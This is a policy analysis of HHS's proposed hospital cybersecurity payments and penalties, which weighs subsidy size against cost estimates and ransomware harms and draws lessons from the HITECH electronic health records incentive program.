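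In the same budget, HHS also proposed merging the Promoting Interoperability Program with four hospital quality programs from 2027, according to HFMA's summary. The merged program would have had its own penalty, starting at two percentage points and rising by one point a year to six. Critical access hospitals would have had to report to it but would have faced no payment cut based on their performance. This appears to conflict with a plan to penalize them through the Promoting Interoperability Program two years later.

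The timing was also a problem. If CMS had kept the existing program's delay, penalties in fiscal year 2029 would have depended on a hospital's practices in 2027. But HHS planned to make the first payments between October 2026 and September 2028, so a hospital paid in 2028 would have received the money too late to affect whether it passed. To avoid this, CMS would have needed a faster way of checking hospitals' practices, or HHS would have had to pay nearly every hospital in the first year.

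These details would have determined how strong the plan was, although agencies often leave them to the regulations that follow a law, and a budget summary has little room for them. If hospitals only had to attest to ten loosely worded practices, CMS would have had little reason to penalize anyone. Hundreds of hospitals might have faced penalties in the first year if auditors had tested every server.

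### How officials defended paying first

HHS officials thought many hospitals had too little money for security and too little reason to spend what they had on it. Payments would address the lack of money, and penalties would give hospitals a reason to spend on security.

On budget day, Becerra acknowledged the cost, saying "It is not cheap," and added that small hospitals in rural and underserved areas could find new technology hard to adopt, according to Fierce Healthcare. In April 2024, Andrea Palm, then the deputy secretary, told AHA's annual meeting that HHS intended to support hospitals as they adopted the practices. She singled out rural hospitals, which might lack the resources to reach the goals on their own (AHA, 2024).

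In a later article for CyberScoop, *How HHS has strengthened cybersecurity of hospitals and health care systems*, Palm gave examples of what the $1.3 billion could pay for. Hospitals could replace outdated technology, get better at finding and fixing flaws, and reduce risks from other companies. This was a broader aim than adding a second login check to every account, and old equipment is often expensive to replace.

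HHS had written in the concept paper that it would not stop at subsidies because "funding and voluntary goals alone" would not change behavior enough across the sector. On the day HHS published the paper, Neuberger called the effects of attacks on hospitals "preventable", according to Industrial Cyber's *New HHS concept paper outlines cybersecurity strategy for healthcare sector*. Health-ISAC noted that HHS again suggested in the March budget that hospitals might lack incentives to prioritize security. Palm said she hoped to work with Congress to "move from a voluntary system to one that requires adoption of those practices".

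According to Fierce Healthcare, she also said HHS had modeled the plan on its earlier programs for certified health information technology. In those programs, the government first paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and later cut Medicare payments to hospitals that had not adopted them.

A CHIME survey gives some support to the officials' view that hospitals differed in what they could afford. CHIME asked members whether they could comply with all twenty goals if these became mandatory without federal financial help. Thirty-three percent said yes, 27 percent said no and 40 percent said maybe. Those who said no may have overstated the need because they had a reason to want federal money. Those who said yes had no such motive, and their answers suggest that a requirement without a subsidy would have been enough for some hospitals.

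Becerra said HHS would support hospitals that were trying, but would eventually stop helping and tell the rest, "You had your chance." He said a poorly protected hospital was "making it difficult for everyone", and that companies could not resist federal oversight and then ask for a bailout after an attack.

In April, AHA repeated to Congress its argument that Medicare cuts would leave hospitals with less money for security (AHA, 2024). The example partly supports this. The hospital with $10 million in base payments would lose $320,000 in its first year of failure, or four fifths of the average subsidy, and would have that much less to fix the problem. But any fine on an organization short of money has the same effect, and the penalty is meant to persuade hospitals to act before they have to pay it.

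Becerra's defense works only if hospitals really had a chance. For the hospitals due to receive the first payments, that depends on whether about $400,000 would have covered the work. The others would have had to pay for the essential practices themselves, so his defense also depends on whether they could have afforded them.

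## Why pay hospitals before penalizing them, and was the money enough?

Whether $400,000 was enough depends on what the payment had to achieve. An attack on a hospital also harms patients and other hospitals, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. HHS could use either a payment or a penalty to get it to spend more. But the case for paying first is that some hospitals cannot raise the money, even for defenses that would save them more than they cost.

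### The harm to patients

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They built a database of ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to hospitals' claims for patients in traditional Medicare, which excludes people in private Medicare plans. In all, 74 attacks affected 163 hospitals. The researchers compared these hospitals with others in the same state, from five weeks before each attack to about five weeks after. They left out hospitals in the same local market because patients might have gone there instead.

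In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25 percent, depending on the type of care. Medicare revenue fell further, by 19 to 41 percent, probably because hospitals could do less for the patients they still treated.

To study deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack, since hospitals could not have chosen these patients in response to it. The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points more than at the comparison hospitals, a relative increase of 21 percent, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 36 percent. In the version Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published in an economics journal, it was 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of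 Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in the hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving it. But hospital deaths rose more, by 36 to 55 percent, in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the increase.

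Cyberattacks can harm patients in many ways. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases from around the world, describes a French hospital that canceled operations because staff could no longer confirm that equipment was sterile. Other hospitals could no longer use networked refrigerators that held blood products.

Attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, according to SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication that covered the research. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, these deaths amount to a loss of $2.6 million to $4.1 million per affected hospital. McGlave and colleagues estimated that the average hospital lost $1.5 million in revenue. On these figures, the attacks harmed patients more than hospitals, even without counting patients outside traditional Medicare.

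### The harm to neighboring hospitals

On May 1, 2021, ransomware struck a health system in San Diego County whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments that belonged to a different system and were working normally:

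| At the two neighboring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Although the departments saw more stroke patients, those patients waited no longer for a brain scan than before, and the few who needed urgent treatment do not seem to have waited longer either. The study had no comparison group, and daily visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attack ended, so something else may have caused part of the increase.

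McGlave and colleagues found the same pattern in national data. Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked hospital. Only about 4 percent of hospitals were attacked during the six years, but the attacks affected a quarter of local hospital markets. The researchers found no increase in deaths at the neighboring hospitals, which were also paid for the extra patients. The harm to neighbors therefore seems to have been mostly crowding and delay, which is a weaker argument for public money than the deaths at the attacked hospitals.

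Short attacks may do much less damage. Dameff and colleagues cite a study of the WannaCry attack, which infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017. The attack lasted less than a day, and the study found no difference in deaths.

A remote hospital may have no other hospital nearby to take its patients. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a Microsoft white paper (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), describes a 2020 attack on Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in southern Oregon. The nearest other hospital is 72 miles away. The attack disrupted care for 28 days, and Sky Lakes had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers. It spent $10 million, far more than the average revenue loss in the Medicare study.

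### Hospitals that cannot raise the money

A financially healthy hospital can borrow to pay for defenses that will save it money later, but one that is nearly out of cash may have to choose between security and keeping enough nurses.

More than 429 of the country's roughly 2,000 rural hospitals were at high financial risk in 2022, judging by their margins and cash reserves, according to figures that Burchfield and colleagues cite. The National Rural Health Association wrote in its *Comments on HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Modifications* (2025) that rural providers operate on "narrow, if not negative" margins, and that high interest rates and aging buildings make it harder for them to get loans.

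McGlave and colleagues put most hospitals' profit margins in the low single digits. A rural hospital with $30 million in annual revenue and a 1 percent margin makes a $300,000 profit, so a new security program costing $300,000 a year would use up all of it.

This argument applies only to hospitals that are short of money. A profitable hospital might also spend too little on security because patients bear much of the harm, but HHS could fix that with a penalty alone. HHS was therefore right to reserve the first $800 million for high-need hospitals. The $500 million it planned to offer every hospital for enhanced practices is harder to defend on these grounds.

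### What the practices would cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the ten essential practices would cost a typical high-need hospital. The available estimates cover different work and vary greatly.

The Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed a rule that covers many of the same practices. HHS expected its rule to cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It assigned half of the first-year cost to employers and others that sponsor health plans. It spread the rest over about 1.8 million health care establishments and outside companies, including pharmacies and doctors' offices, at an average of $1,235 a year each. Axios' *Cyber crackdown could cost hospitals billions* (2026) presented the $9 billion and $6 billion totals as costs to hospitals.

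That average is almost useless for judging the subsidy. If it were right for a hospital, $400,000 would pay for more than 300 years of compliance. HHS assumed that an analyst could set up multifactor authentication in an hour and a half, for $180, and divide up a network in four and a half hours, for $540. A small doctor's office might manage that, but a hospital with hundreds of staff accounts and old scanners could not. HHS also counted only the cost of labor, leaving out equipment and software.

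Health care groups said the estimate was far too low. AAMC (2025), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, wrote that HHS had "grossly underestimated the costs". CHIME warned that the rule could threaten the financial stability of the health system. But Digital Health Insights reported that when more than 100 organizations asked HHS to withdraw the rule, their letter gave no details of the financial burden.

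New York's estimate is more useful because it is specific to hospitals and separates them by size. The state's health department prepared it for a hospital security rule after talking with hospitals, and the New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Revised Proposed Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) reprints it. A hospital with weak defenses would need $250,000 to $10 million to set up a security program, then $50,000 to $2 million a year. The state finished the rule in October 2024, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *General Hospital Cybersecurity Requirements Take Effect in New York* (2024) gives the same yearly range.

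Microsoft arrived at a much lower figure after assessing more than 250 rural hospitals. It estimated that an average rural hospital could deal with its basic risks for $30,000 to $40,000, The Record reported. This one-time cost would cover only the most urgent problems, according to Digital Health Insights. Microsoft sells security products, which it offers to rural hospitals at a discount, so it has a reason to make the work look affordable.

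The table shows what the average subsidy would cover under each estimate. The New York calculation uses the lowest starting cost, $250,000, which leaves $150,000 for running the program.

| Estimate | Cost to start | Cost each year after | How far $400,000 would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rural hospital | $30,000–$40,000 | Not estimated | At least ten times the starting cost |
| New York, fewer than 10 beds | $250,000 or more | $50,000–$200,000 | Start, plus 9 months to 3 years |
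| New York, 10 to 100 beds | $250,000 or more | $200,000–$500,000 | Start, plus 4 to 9 months |
| New York, more than 100 beds | $250,000 or more | $2 million | Start, plus about 4 weeks |

The New York figures probably overstate the cost of the essential practices, because they cover a whole security program, including a chief security officer and network monitoring. Many hospitals also already pay for part of such a program. But Microsoft's figure leaves out the cost of maintaining defenses. For a small hospital that needs a modest program, the middle rows of the table are the best guide available.

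A single payment runs out mainly because of the cost of staff. Experts made this point about a bill from Senators Wyden and Warner that offered the same $800 million and $500 million. David Chaddock, a security consultant at West Monroe, called the money "a little drop in the ocean", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Steve Cagle, head of the health security company Clearwater, said that hospitals need several people with different skills and that the government was "not going to give them enough people". Some small hospitals have only one or two IT staff.

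Both men work for companies that sell security services to hospitals, but HHS's own wage figures support them. HHS valued an information security analyst's time, including benefits and overhead, at about $120 an hour, or roughly $250,000 a year. The average subsidy would pay for one analyst for 19 months. Keeping an analyst on duty day and night would cost over $1 million a year. The essential practices don't require that, though, and a small hospital could share an outside monitoring service with other hospitals.

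New York offered its hospitals much more. The state released $650 million for technology at health facilities, partly to help hospitals comply with the security rule. That would be $3.4 million for each of the 191 hospitals in the state's estimate, but the money was also for other technology.

### When it pays a hospital to adopt the practices

A hospital that thinks only about its finances will adopt the practices if

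C − S < A + (q × P)

Here C is the cost of the practices and S is the subsidy. A is the amount the hospital expects to save by avoiding attacks, P is the penalty for not adopting the practices, and q is the chance that the government enforces the penalty.

The subsidy affects a hospital's choice to adopt the security practices only if the hospital would lose the money by not adopting them. HHS did not say whether it would take money back from hospitals that failed to adopt them. If hospitals could keep the money either way, it would ease a shortage of cash but give them no extra reason to spend it on security.

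Suppose a small rural hospital receives the fixed price per stay and $10 million a year in Medicare base payments. Suppose also that its cybersecurity costs are the lowest in New York's range for a hospital with 10 to 100 beds, $250,000 to start and $200,000 a year. Over the five fiscal years from October 2026, when HHS planned to start the cybersecurity payments, its costs would total $1.25 million.

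Its savings from avoiding attacks are harder to estimate. About 4 percent of hospitals suffered an attack over six years, or 0.7 percent a year. Attacks became more frequent during that time, so suppose the chance is now 2 percent a year. Suppose also that an attack would cost the hospital $2 million and that the practices would halve the chance of one. The hospital would then expect to save 1 percent of $2 million, or $20,000 a year.

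The table compares this hospital with an average critical access hospital that faces the same costs and risks. The penalties are the maximum amounts for 2029 through 2031.

| Over five years | Hospital on the fixed price | Critical access hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the practices (C) | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Subsidy (S) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost left to the hospital (C − S) | $850,000 | $850,000 |
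| Losses avoided (A) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Penalties avoided (P) | $1,060,000 | $270,000 |
| Gain from adopting if the penalty is certain (A + P) | $1,160,000 | $370,000 |

If the hospital on the fixed price is certain it would be penalized for not adopting the practices, it adopts them, because $850,000 is less than $1.16 million. Without the subsidy, adopting would cost the full $1.25 million, so paying the penalty would be slightly cheaper. Without the penalty, the hospital would save only $100,000 by adopting. In this example, the hospital adopts the practices only if there is both a subsidy and a penalty.

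The critical access hospital does not adopt even if the penalty is certain. Medicare pays these hospitals according to their costs, so it would repay part of the spending. But if Medicare covered 40 percent of the remaining $850,000, the hospital would still have to pay $510,000 to gain $370,000.

These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of an attack. If an attack cost $10 million, as at Sky Lakes, each hospital would expect to save $500,000 over the five years, and the critical access hospital would almost break even without any penalty. Many hospital managers also care about their patients and would spend more than the formula implies, though a manager who has never seen an attack might spend less.

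### If hospitals expect a delay

The hospital on the fixed price adopts the practices only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 71 percent. At 50 percent, it would spend $850,000 for an expected gain of $630,000, so it does not adopt them.

A short delay would have a similar effect. If Congress moved the penalties back by one year, the hospital would face $640,000 in penalties by 2031 instead of $1.06 million, and adopting in 2026 would no longer pay. If the hospital still believed the penalty was coming, it would probably put off the work rather than abandon it, since $420,000 a year in penalties is more than the $200,000 it costs to run the program.

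Hospitals had good reason to expect a delay, because a presidential election and two congressional elections would take place before the first penalty in October 2028. The proposed HIPAA rule shows how deadlines can slip. In May 2026, Axios reported that HHS might finish the rule that month, while industry groups were still pressing for more time. HHS now expects to finish it no earlier than July 2027.

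Doubts about a penalty can also make it less likely. If hundreds of hospitals put off the work because they expect Congress to delay the penalty, enforcing it would mean cutting payments to all of them at once, including some close to bankruptcy. That would give Congress a strong reason to delay. Paying first helps because a hospital that has taken $400,000 to do the work has a weaker case for more time. This may be the best argument for the order HHS chose, but it holds only if the payment is large enough to cover the work.

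### Waiting for the money

When HHS published its plan, a high-need hospital that was about to buy better defenses had a reason to wait two and a half years and let Medicare pay. In the example above, waiting would increase the hospital's expected losses from attacks by about $50,000, but it might gain $400,000. Its patients would face the extra risk while it waited. If Congress never approved the money, the hospital would have gone without the protection and received no subsidy.

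A hospital that had already invested in the essential practices might get no payment, because HHS wanted the money to help hospitals adopt them. A neighboring hospital that had spent nothing could receive $400,000. Hospitals that notice this may delay investing the next time they expect a government program.

HHS could have reduced both problems by promising to cover whatever high-need hospitals spent after it announced the plan. It could also have paid every high-need hospital that met the standard, no matter how early. But some of the $800 million would then have gone to hospitals that would have acted without it, leaving less for those with the weakest defenses.

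### Was the benefit "extremely limited"?

The American Hospital Association (AHA) called the benefit per hospital "extremely limited" in *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget* (2024), a statement to a House subcommittee. AHA gave no supporting figures, but it was right about most hospitals. An equal share of the $500 million would be $125,000, about 0.05 percent of the average general hospital's 2019 revenue, which McGlave and colleagues put at $228 million. That share would pay for about three weeks of a large hospital's security program, which New York estimated at $2 million a year.

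For the high-need hospitals, AHA's claim is too strong. A payment of $400,000 is more than 4 percent of what an average critical access hospital receives from Medicare in a year. It is many times the cost of fixing the urgent problems Microsoft found. It could also start a modest program at the low end of New York's range, but would not keep it going for long.

Covering the whole cost in the example for all 2,000 high-need hospitals would take $2.5 billion over five years, about three times what HHS requested. But a subsidy doesn't have to cover the whole cost if hospitals expect to be penalized for not adopting. The hospital on the fixed price would need a little over $90,000 to make adoption worthwhile if the penalty were certain, and about $620,000 if it thought the chance of a penalty was 50 percent. It would still need enough cash to begin the work.

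A critical access hospital would need about $630,000 even if the penalty were certain and Medicare covered 40 percent of the remaining cost. The $800 million was therefore most clearly too small for these hospitals, which were probably the majority of those HHS wanted to help. HHS could have offered them more by giving less to hospitals that could fund the work themselves. If it had added the $500 million for enhanced practices to the first payments, the average payment would have risen from $400,000 to $650,000.

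## Did paying first and penalizing later work for electronic health records?

Paying first and penalizing later worked for most hospitals. Congress created a program of payments and penalties for electronic records in 2009, and the share of American hospitals with such records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. HHS modeled its 2024 security plan on that program. But the average hospital received about eleven times as much for its records as HHS proposed to pay a high-need hospital for security, and hospitals had begun to buy records systems on their own before the program began.

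### How the program worked

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus law. The act contained both the payments and the penalties. *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it "a comprehensive program of financial carrots and sticks".

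To earn a Medicare payment, a hospital first needed a certified records system. The vendor had to attest that its product met HHS's criteria and then pass tests run by an independent certifying body. The hospital also had to show "meaningful use" of the system. In the first stage, staff had to electronically record information including patients' medications, allergies and diagnoses, and doctors had to enter medication orders on a computer for more than 30 percent of the patients who took medication. Every year, the hospital had to report its results through a CMS website and attest that they were true. CMS planned to make the requirements harder in later stages.

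Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, was more generous at the start, paying hospitals in their first year just for adopting, installing or upgrading a certified system. These payments made up nearly $3.0 billion of the $6.6 billion in incentive payments that hospitals got from Medicaid, according to CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018).

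For most hospitals, the first year's Medicare payment followed a formula:

($2,000,000 + $200 × D) × M

Here D is the number of patients the hospital discharged in a year after the first 1,150 and up to about the 23,000th. M is Medicare's share of the days patients spent in the hospital. The payment fell by a quarter of the original amount each year and ended after four years, so a hospital could collect a total of two and a half times its first payment.

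A hospital with 5,000 discharges a year, 3,850 of them eligible for the per-discharge payment, and a Medicare share of 40 percent would have received a first payment of $2.77 million times 0.4, or about $1.1 million. Over four years, it would have collected about $2.8 million from Medicare, plus any Medicaid payments. For critical access hospitals, CMS instead covered part of what they spent on computers and software.

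The payment formula rewarded speed, because a hospital had to start by 2013 to collect the full amount. It also rewarded hospitals that had installed electronic records before 2009, which qualified on the same terms as everyone else. HHS's security plan had no clear equivalent to this formula.

### What the government spent

By September 2018 the two programs had paid $38.4 billion, according to CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018). Of this, $21.8 billion went to 5,007 hospitals, an average of about $4.3 million each. Most of the rest went to doctors and other professionals.

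A typical payment for a single year was smaller. Half of the hospitals that Medicare paid for 2012 got less than $1.4 million, and payments ranged from $4,827 to $4.7 million, according to *Electronic Health Records* (2013), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Reichard (2012) reported a median Medicaid payment of $613,512 in 2011.

Even these sums did not cover the whole cost. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) put the cost of installing and running an advanced system at $10 million or more for an average-sized hospital. It estimated that the average hospital without one in 2008 could expect $5.3 million in subsidies, which left a gap of at least $4.7 million. At 2027 rates, a hospital with $50 million a year in Medicare base payments would lose $1.2 million a year to the program's full penalty,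 so four years of penalties would roughly equal the gap. A manager who expected the penalty to be enforced and the records to be of some use therefore had good reason to buy a system.

### How much of the increase the program caused

Hospitals might have bought records systems even without the payments. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard tested this in a 2017 *Health Affairs* study. They followed 4,268 eligible hospitals and 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. The ineligible hospitals were mainly rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals, as AHA (2016) noted of an earlier study.

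The figures below are average annual increases in the adoption rate, in percentage points, from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

| | 2008–2010, before the payments | 2011–2015, after they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

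Adoption sped up in both groups, and Adler-Milstein and Jha assumed that it would have sped up equally without the program. On that assumption, the program added about 8 percentage points a year (11.0 minus 3.2), or roughly 40 points over five years. About 15 percent of eligible hospitals had electronic records in 2010, so without the program adoption would have reached only about 47 percent by 2015, instead of about 86 percent.

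The assumption is open to doubt. Psychiatric hospitals treat different patients from general hospitals and need different software, so general hospitals might have sped up adoption more even if Congress had done nothing. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that the groups were not a perfect match, but the program was national and they had no better comparison, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System Change*.

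They also could not tell which part of the law had worked. Besides the payments, HITECH created the certification system and 62 regional centers that helped doctors and small hospitals choose and install records. The centers alone received $657 million, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared with the $800 million HHS later requested for all high-need hospitals.

A more serious problem for anyone copying the program is that the study cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, because eligible hospitals faced both and ineligible hospitals faced neither. The number of hospitals receiving payments rose from 2,327 for 2011 to 4,277 for 2013, which was both the last year a hospital could start and still collect the full payments and the first year whose results could lead to a penalty.

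Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different method. They looked at 854 independent hospitals (those outside hospital chains) and calculated how much each could expect from the program relative to its costs. Hospitals that stood to gain more adopted faster after the law passed. By 2011, 77 percent had signed a contract for at least one of two advanced functions, against an estimated 67 percent without the payments. The economists thought independent hospitals would have reached 77 percent by 2013 anyway, so the program had sped up adoption by about two years.

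The government paid an average of $6.2 million to each independent hospital that adopted electronic health records, but only 10 of every 77 adopters did so because of the payments. The estimated cost of each additional adoption was therefore about $48 million ($6.2 million × 77 ÷ 10), several times the price of a typical system.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter when it signed a contract for one advanced function, and by that measure 48 percent of independent hospitals had already adopted in 2008. Their analysis stopped in 2011, before most of the money had gone out, and left out critical access hospitals. They estimated that a hospital's yearly chance of adopting rose by about 70 percent on average, but the estimate is imprecise, and they could rule out only increases smaller than 22 percent. Even they cannot fully separate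 the effect of payments from that of penalties, because a hospital with many Medicare patients could expect more of both.

The program probably caused a large increase in adoption, and certainly paid many hospitals for adopting records they would have adopted anyway. Dranove and colleagues suggested that the government might have achieved the same use of records much more cheaply, and pointed to the penalties already in the law. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has never tried the penalties alone.

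### The penalties in practice

CMS began cutting payments on October 1, 2014, the start of fiscal year 2015, about three and a half years after the first Medicare incentive payments. The cuts grew in steps, according to CMS's *2019 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2018). The last column applies each step to the 2027 market basket increase of 3.2 percent.

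| Fiscal year of the cut | Year in which the hospital failed | Share of the increase lost | Loss at 2027 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2013 | 25% | 0.8 points |
| 2016 | 2014 | 50% | 1.6 points |
| 2017 onward | 2015 onward | 75% | 2.4 points |

Few hospitals lost money to the penalties. A CMS official said in January 2015 that a little more than 200 would have their payments cut that year, or between 4 and 5 percent of the roughly 4,600 eligible hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *CMS Downplays Impact of 2015 Penalties for MU Non-Compliance* (2015). By 2016, 98 percent had met the requirements of the first or second stage at some point, according to Healthcare IT News' *CMS announces 2017 hospital payment adjustments for EHR Incentive Program*. In both 2017 and 2018 CMS put the share of compliant hospitals at over 96 percent.

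Some of the remaining hospitals avoided the cut through hardship exemptions, which CMS granted case by case. Its fact sheets list the grounds for an exemption but not how many hospitals received one. Because over 96 percent of hospitals complied in those later years, fewer than 200 can have needed an exemption.

Doctors did much worse under the same law. CMS told more than 257,000 of them, over half of those eligible, that it would cut their payments in 2015. The number fell to 209,000 in 2016 and 171,000 in 2017, according to Health Data Management's *171K clinicians facing MU payment reductions in 2017*. CMS played down the cuts, saying very few doctors would lose more than $5,000. A doctor with a small Medicare practice could sensibly accept that loss rather than buy and learn a new system. A critical access hospital could make the same choice about the security penalty.

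The date of the first hospital penalty held, but the requirements behind it kept moving:

- In late 2011, HHS pushed the second stage back to 2014 for some participants, as a headline on Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS Paid $1.84B in Medicare, Medicaid EHR Incentives So Far* records.
- In 2015, CMS changed the second stage and its reporting period so late in the year that it let hospitals and doctors claim hardship for that reason alone. Congress passed a law to make applying easier, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Incentive Program Updates* (2016).
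- For 2018, CMS let hospitals stay on the modified second stage and report on only 90 days of use, according to AHA's *CMS releases FY 2018 inpatient PPS final rule* (2017).

Almost four fifths of the money Medicare paid hospitals was for meeting the first and easiest stage. The later stages were delayed, as a hospital might have expected in 2011, but the penalty was not. That is encouraging for HHS's approach, since a hospital that waited for Congress to cancel the penalty would have lost its subsidy and then part of its Medicare income. But it also shows that pressure to relent is likely to lead to easier requirements, because CMS can ease them by regulation with much less fuss than Congress would face in repealing a penalty.

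Medicare's subsidy payments to most hospitals ended with program year 2016, but CMS still cuts the rates of hospitals that don't meet the requirements, now through the Promoting Interoperability Program.

### Claims that nobody checked

CMS depended heavily on what hospitals and doctors reported about themselves. A year after the Medicare payments began, GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (April 2012) recommended better checks, and HHS agreed with most of its recommendations.

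The HHS inspector general later estimated in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments...* that Medicare had wrongly paid $729.4 million, or 12 percent of the total, to doctors and other professionals who had not met the requirements. Those professionals in the sample had not kept evidence for what they had attested, and CMS had done little to check.

Hospitals did better in a separate audit. The inspector general found errors in 50 of 99 sampled payments, but they came to less than 1 percent of the money. Errors in all such payments from 2013 to 2017 came to an estimated $93.6 million out of $10.8 billion, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Made an Estimated $93.6 Million in Incorrect Medicare Electronic Health Record...*. Medicare's contractors had not checked the figures that hospitals used in the payment formula, and CMS had left maternity days out of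 the calculation. States had also overpaid hospitals by $66.7 million through Medicaid, again because hospitals got the calculation wrong.

These are mostly arithmetic mistakes, so they are little help in judging whether the hospitals used their records as they had attested. Some may not have. *Pre-pandemic assessment*, a study based on an American Hospital Association survey, found that only 73 percent of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had even a basic electronic records system in 2019, yet CMS had counted over 96 percent of eligible hospitals as meaningful users in 2018. The survey used its own definition of a basic system and covered a somewhat different group of hospitals, which may explain the whole difference.

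Vendors could cheat as well. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest sellers of records software, three of its founders and some employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit without a finding of liability. The government alleged that the company had obtained its certification by deceiving the body that tested its software. To be certified, the software had to be able to look up any drug code in a standard database. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* (2017), the company instead put only the 16 codes that the test required into the software. The government also alleged that the software failed to reliably check for drug interactions or accurately log what users did.

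Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, brought it to light by suing on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million of the settlement. The software had passed the certifying body's tests.

Hospitals or their vendors could use the same trick to pass a security mandate if they knew exactly what an auditor would check. The faulty log is also a security problem in itself, because after a break-in investigators need to know who opened which records.

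### Records that other hospitals could not read

Congress made exchanging records part of the legal definition of meaningful use, but exchange lagged. Adler-Milstein and Jha themselves wrote that "real challenges remain" in getting systems to share data and in making them easy to use, Healthcare Dive reported. In its case against eClinicalWorks, the government claimed that doctors could not reliably move patients' data to another vendor's software. In April 2018, nine years after the law passed, CMS renamed the program to emphasize exchange.

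Hospitals had less reason to want to share records than to keep them electronically. A hospital gets some of the benefit of keeping good electronic charts, but the benefit of sending a chart elsewhere goes to the patient and the next hospital, which may be a competitor. The program worked best where the government paid hospitals to do something they partly wanted to do. Hospitals' incentive to improve security is weak for the same reason, since others bear much of the harm from an attack.

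### Which hospitals fell behind

Small hospitals were slower from the start. For 2012, ordinary hospitals were nearly twice as likely as critical access hospitals to earn a Medicare payment, and the largest third of hospitals were twice as likely as the smallest third, GAO found. Most of the small ones eventually caught up on the basics. The gap moved to more advanced systems, as the 2019 figures in *Pre-pandemic assessment* show:

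| Hospitals | Basic system | Comprehensive system |
|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 95% | 84% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 88% | 74% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 73% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% |
| Rural | 83% | 53% |

Size and location are only rough guides to a hospital's wealth. But *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals* also found that hospitals in poorer areas are less able to exchange records electronically. Factors such as size, location and ownership accounted for about 60 percent of that gap.

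Poverty does not fully explain the differences in adoption either. In 2019, only 43 percent of for-profit hospitals had comprehensive systems, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 78 percent of nonprofit hospitals. Yet Adler-Milstein had found that the program had its largest effect on for-profit hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. They seem to have bought what earned them the payment, and many bought nothing more.

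Half of small hospitals still lacked a comprehensive records system ten years after the law passed, even though small rural hospitals got help from the regional centers and far more money in the 2010s than HHS would have given them for security. This is the most worrying result for HHS's plan, because its enhanced security practices would probably have left small hospitals behind in the same way.

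### How far the precedent carries over

On paper the two programs look alike:

| | Electronic records | HHS's security plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money for hospitals | $21.8 billion paid by September 2018 | $1.3 billion requested |
| Average payment | About $4.3 million | About $400,000 for each high-need hospital |
| Time from first payments to first penalty | About three and a half years | Two years |
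| Largest penalty for most hospitals | 75% of the market basket increase | 100%, plus 1% off the base payment from 2031 |
| Legal basis | One act with both payments and penalties | A budget request |

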